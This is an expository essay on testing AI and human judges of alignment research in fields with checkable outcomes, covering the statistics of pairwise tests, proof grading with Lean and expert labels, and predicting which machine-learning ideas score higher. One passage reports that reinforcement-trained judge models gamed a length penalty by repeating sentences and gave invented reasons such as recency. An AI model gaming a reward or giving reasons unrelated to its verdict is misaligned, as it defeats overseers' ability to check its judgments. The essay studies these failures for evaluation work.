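# Testing judges of alignment research on fields with checkable outcomes

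## Why judges of alignment research are tested in other fields

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people in charge of them. Like other fields, it depends on reviewers, funders and senior researchers who can tell good work from bad when they decide what to accept, fund or do next. AI models have begun to help with this judging, and as they also write more of the research, people will have time to read a smaller share of it. A *research judge* is a person, an AI model or a panel that rates, ranks or accepts pieces of research. Before anyone lets a research judge make real decisions, there should be some evidence that its verdicts are good.

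Validating a judge means comparing its verdicts with outcomes learned independently of it. Weather forecasters are easy to validate because the next day's weather shows whether they were right, and they can't influence it. In research, the equivalent is an *outcome label*, a record of what later turned out to be true, such as whether a proof survived checking or whether a second laboratory repeated an experiment and got the same result. If the label is only another expert's opinion, a high score shows that the judge agrees with experts but leaves open whether the experts are right.

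### Where alignment work has an answer key

In November 2024, Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) built on the distinction. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A *fuzzy task*, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, lacks such criteria, and competent people may disagree about the result.

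A task can be fuzzy without being difficult. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, but the task is fuzzy because few people could write down the rule they used. A proof, by contrast, may take decades to find and still be crisp. Fuzzy tasks are a problem for validation when human judgment of them is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute say that alignment research is full of such tasks.

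*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) makes a related distinction within alignment research, between empirical and conceptual work. An example of empirical work is the finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that language models they fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned in other ways as well. Anyone who doubts this can repeat the experiment. An example of conceptual work is the analysis by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) of risks from learned optimization, the possibility that training produces a model that itself optimizes for some goal, perhaps not the one its developers intended. When that paper appeared, readers could do little more than think about the argument and dispute it.

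Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, regardless of the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as checkable because physicists could test it against measurements and check its mathematics. The classification also depends on whether a test exists when someone has to judge the work. Some early arguments about deceptive models and methods for supervising AI have since become testable by experiment, because models became capable enough to experiment on.

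A *conceptual question* is one with no accessible answer key and no agreed method, on which arguments can still make progress. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory and whether humans have free will. Nobody can mark an answer to either as correct, but people can say with less controversy whether a particular argument for or against utilitarianism is good, especially when they see it beside existing arguments. A judge of conceptual work can therefore assess arguments, but there is no outcome to compare its verdicts with.

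### Why alignment supplies few labels

Part of the shortage exists because alignment is a young field. Carlsmith points out that it has few examples of the kind of work people would want more of, and few experts who could give feedback on it. More time and money would help with that.

They would help less with the shortage of settled questions. Alignment research is ultimately about whether a powerful model, once deployed, acts against its developers' intentions. Bowkis and colleagues observe that researchers cannot safely put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. So researchers study substitutes: evaluations of honesty, attempts to provoke bad behavior, signals from inside the network, and weaker models with planted faults. How much these substitutes reveal about how a powerful model would act once deployed is itself a fuzzy question.

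There is also no agreement on what would count as an outcome. Someone labeling the learned-optimization paper as good or bad might count its citations, check whether later experiments found the behavior it described, or check whether it changed what AI companies do. These methods could easily produce different labels. Expert opinion does not settle which label is right because, as Carlsmith notes, researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so an AI model could match some "top human experts" only by disagreeing with others.

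*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) lists areas of alignment research where progress has become measurable. Automated audits, in which one model tries to lure another into misbehaving, give a rough score for how well-behaved a production model is, and automated attacks give a similar score for safeguards. Leike also thinks alignment researchers spend only a small fraction of their time on decisions of taste. This is a fair argument for getting on with the measurable parts, but it provides no labels for the conceptual parts, and Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite much of a year's effort.

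### How many pairs a test needs

The short supply of labels matters because testing a judge takes more than a handful, as simple arithmetic shows.

The usual format is the pair. A judge sees two proposals, papers or proofs and picks the better one, and *pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the pick matches the label. Guessing gives 50%. Each pair thus behaves like the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for tests of language models. If a judge gets a share p of n independent pairs right, the standard error of that share is

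√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) includes a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. If a judge gets 60% of the pairs right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 0.051, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. That result is consistent with the judge having no skill or a good deal of it.

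A margin describes a result already in hand. Someone planning a test needs its *power*, the probability that the test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. To tell a judge with true accuracy p from a coin, the number of pairs must be at least

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where 1.96 guards against the false alarm and 0.84 secures the 80%. For a 60% judge this gives (0.980 + 0.412)/0.1 = 13.92, which squares to about 194 pairs. With 92 pairs the same judge would beat chance convincingly only about half the time. The requirement climbs steeply as skill shrinks: 47 pairs suffice for a 70% judge, and a 55% judge takes 783.

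Choosing between two judges is harder still. Suppose one has a true accuracy of 65% and the other of 60%, and each sees its own set of pairs. Then each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.05²

or about 1,470 pairs. If both see the same pairs the number falls, because some pairs are easy for everyone and some are hard for everyone, and that shared difficulty cancels out when one compares the judges pair by pair. How far it falls depends on how closely their hits and misses go together. At a correlation of 0.5 about 735 pairs are enough, and the same 735 serve both judges.

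In Miller's worked example, which assumes less random variation in the answers, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. One test built from machine-learning papers has 1,585 pairs, which gives a margin of about 2.5 points. Conceptual alignment research has no source of outcome labels on that scale.

A tester with few pairs can detect somewhat smaller gaps by asking the model each question several times and averaging the results. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a gap of 13.2 points if each model answers once and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. But averaging reduces only the randomness in a model's answers, not the randomness in which questions were chosen for the test.

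### When pairs share an item

All these numbers hold only if the pairs are independent, and pairs in real tests often overlap. The 92 pairs in TASTE draw on 50 proposals. Before Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten appearances, one appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. A judge could gain or lose almost a quarter of the test depending on how well it read that one proposal.

When pairs share proposals, the amount of information lost depends on how strongly the judge's successes on those pairs correlate. The 92 pairs have 184 places for 50 proposals, so each proposal appears in about 3.7 pairs on average, and an average pair shares a proposal with at least 5.4 others. If the judge's successes on two pairs with a common proposal correlate at 0.1, the variance of its score grows by a factor of 1 + 5.4 × 0.1, or 1.54. The 92 pairs then carry as much information as 60 independent ones, and the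 margin of error widens from 10 points to 12.4. At a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample is about 44 pairs and the margin is 14 points.

Overlap of this general kind has large effects in practice. DROP, a reading comprehension test, asks many questions about each passage. When Miller allowed for this in real model results, the standard error was 1.34 points, against 0.44 when every question was treated as independent. The problem seems to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would turn a reported margin of error of 10 points into one of about 17 to 25. Card and colleagues also found in 2020 that language test sets of standard size have too few questions for many of the effects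 that papers report as significant. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes a sample size calculator because of that finding.

### The proposal and its two conditions

The proposal is to test the judge in a *proxy domain*, a field with outcome labels, because the field of interest has too few. The *target* is the work one wants the judge for, in this case conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith suggests an experiment of this sort for methods that help people evaluate work beyond their own expertise. Researchers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who are not string theorists can use the model to reach those results. Bowkis and colleagues likewise recommend research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training data ends. They also recommend tasks that a specialist can mark easily and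 a layperson cannot, with the specialist's marking as the answer key.

Good performance in a proxy domain is a reason to trust a judge on alignment research only if the proxy domain has trustworthy labels and the judge's skill *transfers*, or carries over, to alignment research.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) classifies tests of research judgment by whether the marks come from experts' preferences or from realized outcomes, and by whether the judge must choose before the outcome exists. Most of the dedicated tests it lists are retrospective, with the judge ranking completed papers. In its own test, a model proposes machine-learning experiments before their results exist, a second AI system runs them, and the mark depends on the scores achieved and the computing time used. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached the same scores as the best human attempts in less than half the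 computing time.

When the labels are human ratings, errors in them limit the score a judge can be expected to reach. This limit is called the *agreement ceiling*. If 80% of the labels are right, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, a perfect judge scores 80%. A judge that is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, because it also gets credit when both it and the label are wrong. Label noise makes the shortage of data worse, too. Distinguishing this judge from random guessing takes 47 pairs with perfect labels and 134 with these.

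Even when the labels are sound, a judge can score well without judging the research. *Leakage* occurs when the model saw the outcome in training or when the text it is given reveals the outcome. For instance, a paper's abstract may say that the method worked, which leaves the model nothing to predict. Dates are the simplest check on what a model saw in training, but testers can get them wrong and count a paper as seen when it wasn't, or as unseen when it was. One reader of the LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* objected that it listed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorized a paper from December 2025.

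A *shortcut* is a surface feature that predicts the label without the skill the test is meant to measure. If the stronger papers in a collection are also longer, a judge can do well by counting pages. Shortcuts can exist without contamination, so checking dates doesn't rule them out. One way to look for them is to test how well a crude rule such as page count does alone, and to give the judge credit only for what it adds to that rule.

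The order of presentation can also distort an AI judge's score, because many models change their answer when the two items are swapped. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests 14 models on 502 two-choice questions, therefore asks each question twice, once in each order. *Swap-consistent accuracy* counts a pair as right only if the judge picks correctly both times. It equals the average accuracy over the two orders minus half the share of pairs on which the pick changes with the order. For example, a judge that knows the answer to 20% of the pairs and otherwise picks whichever item comes first has an average accuracy of 60% but a swap-consistent accuracy of 20%.

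On the stricter, swap-consistent measure, the chance score depends on how a judge guesses. A judge that always picks the first item scores zero, one that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that guesses but keeps the same answer after the swap scores 50%. A swap-consistent score of 45% may therefore reflect real skill, and it is not directly comparable to an ordinary accuracy of 55%.

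Transfer is the harder condition to check, because checking it directly would require labels that the target domain lacks. Proxy domains may also overstate a judge's ability, because the tasks people use to test models tend to overlap with those developers use to train them, as both are chosen for being easy to grade. *Benchmarking real work*, another LessWrong post, argues that benchmarks overestimate the capability of models for this reason, and adds, on anecdotal evidence, that models seem to do worse on tasks that humans grade by hand. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed their tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback.

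Carlsmith concedes that the fields most like conceptual alignment work, such as philosophy and futurism, are also those where ground truth is hardest to get. Still, analytic philosophers agree fairly well on what makes an objection forceful, though not on the big questions, and one can test a model's forecasts on events that happened after its training data ends. But the fields with the most reliable labels tend to be the least like conceptual alignment work. Mathematics has the most reliable labels of all, since a computer can sometimes check every step of a proof.

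## Mathematics: judging proofs whose correctness can be settled

To label a proof right or wrong, an expert can read and grade it, or someone can translate it into a formal language and have a computer check it. Recent projects usually use Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

A short example shows what each label certifies. It is a flawed proof that if 12 divides the square of a whole number n, then 6 divides n.

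1. Suppose that 12 divides n².
2. Since 6 divides 12, 6 also divides n².
3. If a whole number d divides n², then d divides n.
4. Therefore 6 divides n.

The claim is true, but the proof is wrong because step 3 is false. For example, 4 divides 36, which is 6², but 4 does not divide 6. A judge who tries the claim on n = 6, 12 and 18 will find nothing wrong with it. To catch the mistake, the judge has to test step 3 separately on values of d other than 6. It also helps to ask what else the argument would prove. Steps 1 and 3 together imply that 12 divides n, but n = 6 is a counterexample.

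The repair is easy. A prime that divides n² must divide n, so 2 and 3 both divide n, and therefore 6 does too. Because of this, one expert might fail the proof while another only takes off some marks. An expert's grade therefore shows whether a competent reader, following particular grading rules, found a mistake that mattered.

Lean would reject step 3. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, barring a bug in the checker. But the accepted proof may differ from the written one. An AI model translating the proof above could drop step 3 and instead check each possible remainder when n is divided by 6, which is a valid argument. Lean would then accept the translation even though the written proof is still wrong.

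Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give examples of such mismatches in practice in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. One is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A Lean proof is therefore a label for the theorem, but it is a label for the written argument only if someone confirms that the two match. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about the worst case, so a tester can't infer from it how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

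### Whether the formal statement says what the paper meant

A theorem's statement can be mistranslated, as well as its proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives the example of a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

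A misstatement that makes a theorem too strong is usually noticed because the proof fails, but one that makes it too weak is harder to notice because the weaker theorem may have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The Xena post counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a tester who took working code as proof of the main result would be wrong in about 13% of these cases. One of these papers is on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, and the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

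Checking a formal statement can also take a lot of reading. In the same month, Axiom Math, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal theorem says, and by mid-November the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one group in the list had the wrong definition, the theorem would probably be false and the proof would have failed.

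Authors can make this checking easier. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026) comes with a separate file that states the theorem using only Lean's standard library and one definition copied from a public collection of conjectures. A mathematician can check that file without reading the proof.

### How well AI models grade written proofs

Because formal proofs give so little information about the written ones, most tests of proof grading use experts' grades as labels. The largest early collection, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), contains 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, about 84% of them at high-school level. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave reasons.

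Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p of about 5%. Independence is a generous assumption here. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. An error subtle enough for one judge to miss is more likely than average to escape the other as well, and then the two agree on the wrong label. The true error rate is therefore probably somewhat above 5%.

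The best AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, matched the human label on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, and on 90.8% by majority vote over five judgments of each proof. The margin of error is about 3.5 points. The paper compares these scores with 90.4% for humans, but that figure is how often two people agreed with each other. By the calculation above, each person is right about 95% of the time. Correcting GPT-5's single-judgment score for errors in the human labels raises it to about 94%, so it is still nearly as accurate as a person.

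Weaker models were much worse at judging proofs than their scores make them look. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% a judge would score by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct.

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested for leakage. The proofs were new, but the models could have seen the competition problems and their official solutions in training, so they gave each judge the official solution along with the proof. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.3 points, while the accuracy of o3, another OpenAI model, rose by 2.8. If being given the solution barely helps a judge, having seen it in training probably doesn't explain the high scores.

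Accuracy depended more on who wrote the proof. Four models judged both their own proofs and other models', and three of them did worst on their own. For example, o3 was right about 76.9% of its own proofs and did better on those of every other model. Models apparently tend to miss their own mistakes when they read a proof they wrote. This matters if AI models are to judge their own research.

A judge can also be useful without being very accurate on single proofs. In another experiment, the model o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then tried to pick the best one. A proof chosen at random was correct 26% of the time. When the model marked each proof separately and chose among the high scorers, its choice was correct 36% of the time. When it compared proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, its choice was correct 47% of the time. This gives some support to testing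 research judges on pairs.

Judges are much less accurate when they have to give finer grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 AI-written solutions to olympiad-style problems. Experts graded each solution from 0 to 7, and a model has to put it in one of four classes, from correct to incorrect. The classes are roughly equal in size, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The most accurate model, o3, got 54.0%. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think got 50.2%, but its grades were closer on average to the experts', so which judge is better depends on whether near misses get partial credit.

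The same paper reports that another automatic grader's scores correlated with experts' at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. These figures are compatible with the 54% because they compare each model's average score over 30 problems, and averaging 30 grades reduces random error by a factor of about 5.5. The models also differed so widely in skill that even a rough grader could rank them.

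Luong and colleagues give a second reason, that this grader had reference solutions and grading guidelines. The Open Proof Corpus experiment suggests that the solutions helped little, at least for right-or-wrong verdicts. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), automatic grades were also close to blind expert scores for whole runs of two Gemini models, but this is again agreement on totals. A research judge usually has to assess one paper at a time, so the relevant measure is its accuracy on single items.

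### Passing bad proofs and failing good ones

An accuracy figure does not show whether a judge tends to pass wrong proofs or fail correct ones. GPT-5 scored 89.3% on the 292 test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, of which about 187 were wrong and 105 correct. It disagreed with the label on about 31 of them. If all 31 were wrong proofs that it passed, it would have accepted 17% of the wrong proofs. If all 31 were correct proofs that it failed, it would have rejected 30% of the correct ones.

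Which of the two is worse depends on the share of submissions that are correct. Suppose one submission in ten is correct, and a judge passes every correct proof and 17% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 submissions, it passes 10 good proofs and about 15 bad ones, so most of what it approves is wrong. This is more of a concern with AI-written proofs because they seldom disclose that the model failed to solve the problem. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues analyzed, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

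Evidence is mixed on whether judges more often miss errors or penalize correct proofs. Luong and colleagues found that their automatic grader sometimes missed high-level errors in logic and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unconventional. Human judges of competition proofs seem to be too lenient more often than too harsh, since overlooked errors caused most of their disagreements.

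*Hard2Verify* (2025) labels each step of a proof, which makes a judge's mistakes easier to locate. It uses leading models' answers to recent olympiad problems, and counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier mistake. In the divisibility proof, steps 3 and 4 would both count as wrong, even though the statement in step 4 is true. A judge that rejected the proof because of step 2 would reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and only step labels can reveal this.

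Correctness labels are less reliable for research-level mathematics. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a test built from research-level problems, several people independently graded answers to 18 questions. Some graders marked correct solutions as wrong because they did not know that a result the model cited existed and applied. An AI judge that knew the result and passed the solution would be scored as wrong against those grades. The sample is small and the test leans toward algebraic geometry, but the problem is probably general because few people know all the literature that a research proof may draw on.

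### Finding known errors in published papers

In a grading test, the judge knows that someone has doubts about the proof, whereas a reviewer of research gets a long paper that looks finished and has to find out whether anything in it is wrong. The SPOT benchmark, from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), tests the reviewer's task on scientific manuscripts with errors that their authors acknowledged or that a retraction notice describes. The judge reads the manuscript and scores a hit if it reports the known error.

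*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used the part of SPOT that covers faulty equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science, which has 26 papers with 29 errors. The best score from the original SPOT work was 21.1%. About a year later, a newer model caught more than half of the errors with a single request. With only 29 errors, a score of 50% has a margin of about 18 points either way, so the exact figure means little, but the improvement is too large to be chance. Leakage could explain some of it. SPOT's creators took care to prevent contamination, but acknowledgements and retraction notices are often public, and a newer model's training data may have included some of them.

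A hit rate also leaves out false alarms. The grader in this test, itself an AI model, checks whether the judge's report contains the known error, so a judge that lists forty suspicious passages gets full credit if one of them is right. To measure false alarms, a tester would need papers known to be sound, and the lack of reported errors in a paper is poor evidence that it is sound. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* acknowledges that its papers may contain other errors that nobody has recorded, and a judge gets no credit for finding these. A judge can also score a hit by naming the right theorem but giving an irrelevant reason.

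A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described how patchy such a record can be. A critic had sent a counterexample to a lemma in one of the mathematician's papers. The lemma was wrong, but the main theorem of that part of the paper did not need it. Earlier in the paper, the authors had misdescribed a definition on which all the later results relied, and neither the critic nor, apparently, the referee had noticed. If a tester had used the critic's report as the answer key, a judge who found only the more serious mistake would have scored zero.

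### What large formalizations reveal about refereeing

Translating a whole body of published work into Lean gives a more systematic record of errors, because Lean must check every step the translation uses. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest case so far, the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by some 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean.

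Most of the problems Axiom found in the articles were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. In 34 noteworthy places, however, the published record did not hold up as written and Axiom had to resolve the difference. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that no group is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the 1986 proof depends. The theorem is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it by another route.

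Like the divisibility proof, the 1986 proof used a false intermediate claim to reach a true theorem. It passed review and stood for forty years after publication. A referee would have been right to judge the theorem true but wrong to judge the proof valid, so anyone building a test from such cases has to specify which judgment they are marking.

Axiom's list of errata could supply labels for a test of this sort. A tester could give a judge the original articles and ask it to find the passages that failed. Even if each of the 34 places was in a different article, they would affect fewer than 7% of the articles, so a judge that approved everything would be right over 93% of the time. The tester should therefore count errors found and false alarms separately. The test would also lose its value for models trained after the errata became public. The tester could label a passage correct only if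 the Lean proof follows its argument, because a different proof of the same result doesn't show whether the original argument works.

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released a far larger collection, *Formal Papers*. It contains 27,939 papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026). Lean has checked the proofs, but some assume well-known theorems because the library had no formal proofs of them. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), says that 1,109 of the records carry a note that a key claim was refuted.

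These notes cover about 4% of the papers, but they are not yet outcome labels. AI agents reviewed the translations, and nobody had contacted the papers' authors. A mismatch may come from an unstated assumption, a convention of the field or a bad translation. An author can turn a note into a label by confirming it. Zeilberger (2026) did this for a paper in the collection, agreeing that one step in the proof of a lemma was faulty and easy to fix. The lemma was true, and Zeilberger suspects that the referees believed it and so read the proof too quickly.

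### Validity and importance

All these labels concern whether an argument is valid. Lean would accept a valid proof that interests no one, and an olympiad grader would not deduct points for being uninteresting.

DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing, generalizing and using it, and that a formal proof cannot replace this process. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton criticize OpenAI's 722 papers, arguing that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this process depends on. This is an argument about what mathematicians can absorb and is no reason to think the proofs invalid. DeMillo and Lipton may also underrate the papers, which claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems that mathematicians had long cared about. But people had chosen these problems as important before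 any AI model started work, so solving them is no evidence that the models could have identified which questions mattered. Later citations are a rough record of which results proved useful, but they also reflect how much attention each result received.

A correct proof can also rest on a bad definition. Suppose an alignment researcher defines a model as honest if it never asserts anything it considers more likely false than true, then proves that a certain training method produces honest models. Lean could check the proof but not whether the definition is a good one. An obvious objection is that a model can mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. A judge who verified every step but missed that objection would do well on all the tests above and still give bad advice about the paper.

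The value of much conceptual alignment work depends on choices of this kind. The 2019 paper on learned optimization is valuable largely to the extent that "a model that itself optimizes for some goal" usefully describes what training can produce. Someone could reason flawlessly from that description and still be wrong about real networks if it does not fit them.

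## Machine-learning papers: predicting which idea will score higher

Machine-learning researchers usually test a method by running it on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. Papers report these scores in tables, often next to those of competing methods, so the literature contains thousands of comparisons with a known winner. A tester can use these comparisons to ask a research judge whether an idea will work before anyone has tried it, a question that does not arise with a finished proof.

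The usual test has four steps:

1. Take two published methods that researchers have run on the same benchmark.
2. Describe each method in prose, leaving out names, dates and results.
3. Tell the judge what the benchmark measures and ask which method scored higher.
4. Compare the answer with the reported scores.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) gives an example in which the goal is to detect cyberattacks in heavy network traffic with few false alarms. One method is a one-class support vector machine, which learns what normal data look like and flags whatever falls outside. The other is a neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns but may need more data. The judge has to decide whether, for this kind of traffic, the neural network's ability to pick up those patterns outweighs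 its possible need for more data.

### A fine-tuned model against 25 experts

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for this task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers for training and 1,585 for testing. People checked the test pairs by hand and fixed or removed the faulty ones. The most common fault was a reversed label, which happens when lower scores are better, as with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text.

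Their judge combined GPT-4.1, *fine-tuned* (trained further) on the 6,000 pairs, with an agent that looks up related papers. It picked the better idea in 77% of the test pairs, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points if the pairs are independent. Models without this extra training did badly, and OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, did no better than guessing even with the same paper search.

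Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. On pairs from that field, the experts scored 48.9% and the fine-tuned system 64.4%. This 15.5-point lead may rest on few pairs. The smallest test that could produce both percentages has 45 pairs, of which the system would have got 29 right and the experts 22. At that size, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points, and a lead of seven pairs could easily be luck. The system also did much worse on the NLP pairs than its 77% average across fields.

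A final test used 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study. Of these, 33 gave a clear winner when compared with their *baseline*, the existing method that the new idea was meant to improve on. The system picked the winner in 21 of the 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The score should also be compared with that of a judge who always picks the baseline, since this judge would do well if most of the new ideas failed.

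### A smaller model and a stricter score

Mule and colleagues took their pairs from PapersWithCode, a now-closed website that ranked methods by their reported scores on each benchmark. They made 11,488 pairs from its NLP leaderboards, 869 of them for testing. An AI model wrote the descriptions. The researchers checked those in the test set against the papers and found that about 8% contained mistakes and another 4% left out something important. One description wrongly included an adversarial component in a simple method. The researchers corrected or removed these cases.

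They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

These scores are swap-consistent, so a judge that guesses afresh each time gets 25%. That explains why Qwen3-8B scored only 20.1% before fine-tuning, or 25.3% when it reasoned first. The 77.1% here and the 77% in the earlier test are therefore different measurements. The fine-tuned models gave the same answer in both orders on more than 85% of pairs, so the best one's ordinary accuracy is between 77% and 85%. GPT-5's could be anywhere from 61% to 81%, depending on how often it changed its answer. Some of its deficit may therefore come from sensitivity to order rather than from weaker knowledge of machine learning.

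Mule and colleagues also trained versions of the model to write out their reasoning before answering. They began with a small set of example explanations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format. The version that produced coherent explanations scored 71.35%, less than the model that answered without explaining. A version trained without the example explanations stopped reasoning partway through training, and when the researchers penalized short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its verdict. Another increasingly gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions had no dates.

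That last version also scored 71.35% and did better than all the other trained models on two tests from outside the original set. Reading its reasons would have done little to help a person check its verdicts.

One of the outside tests has 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. The best fine-tuned model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Mule and colleagues count this as generalization to new fields, since random guessing gives 25%. But a judge with no skill that keeps its answer on 85% of pairs after the swap would get 42.5%. If the fine-tuned model was as consistent here as on the main test, it was right on between 49% and 58% of the pairs where it kept its answer, which is weak evidence of skill. The test is also harder than the main one, because it includes pairs with nearly equal scores.

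The best small model scored 67.5% on the other outside test, a 1,750-pair version of the one Wen and colleagues built. This is much stronger evidence, because ordinary accuracy can't be lower than swap-consistent accuracy, so no assumption about consistency could bring the result near chance. Mule and colleagues compare this score with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 got with paper search but no fine-tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's 77% is a more informative comparison, although the two sets of pairs are not identical. Evidently some of what the small model learned from leaderboards also holds for pairs that others compiled from conference papers in several areas of AI.

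### Leakage, shortcuts and publication bias

Wen and colleagues guarded against leakage by using test papers that came out after GPT-4.1's training data ends. This protects their own result, but not necessarily the results of other models on the same pairs, because those models' training data may end later.

Mule and colleagues put 80% of the ideas from each period on a leaderboard into training and the rest into testing, so that both parts of their main set would cover the same years instead of being split by date. No idea appears in both parts, but a model can still learn from the training pairs which kinds of method won on a leaderboard in a given period, and is then tested on other methods from the same leaderboard and period. The models may also have read many of the papers before any fine-tuning. However, GPT-5 had the same opportunity and scored 61.1%, which suggests that having seen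 the papers is not enough to do well.

To check whether their system relied on shortcuts, Wen and colleagues gave a language model small batches of pairs, sorted into the ideas the system preferred and the ones it rejected, and asked how the two groups differed. They did this 500 times. For each feature the model suggested, they measured the system's accuracy separately on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and on pairs where it did not. A system that relied entirely on one feature would score 100% on the first kind of pair and 0% on the second. Averaged over 289 features, the system scored 81.3% on the first kind and 68.5% on the second.

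For 34 of the features, accuracy fell below 62% when the feature did not favor the winner. Two of the clearest examples were the system's preferences for more complex ideas and for ideas specialized for a particular task. The system showed no such dependence on mathematical complexity, new architectures or novelty itself.

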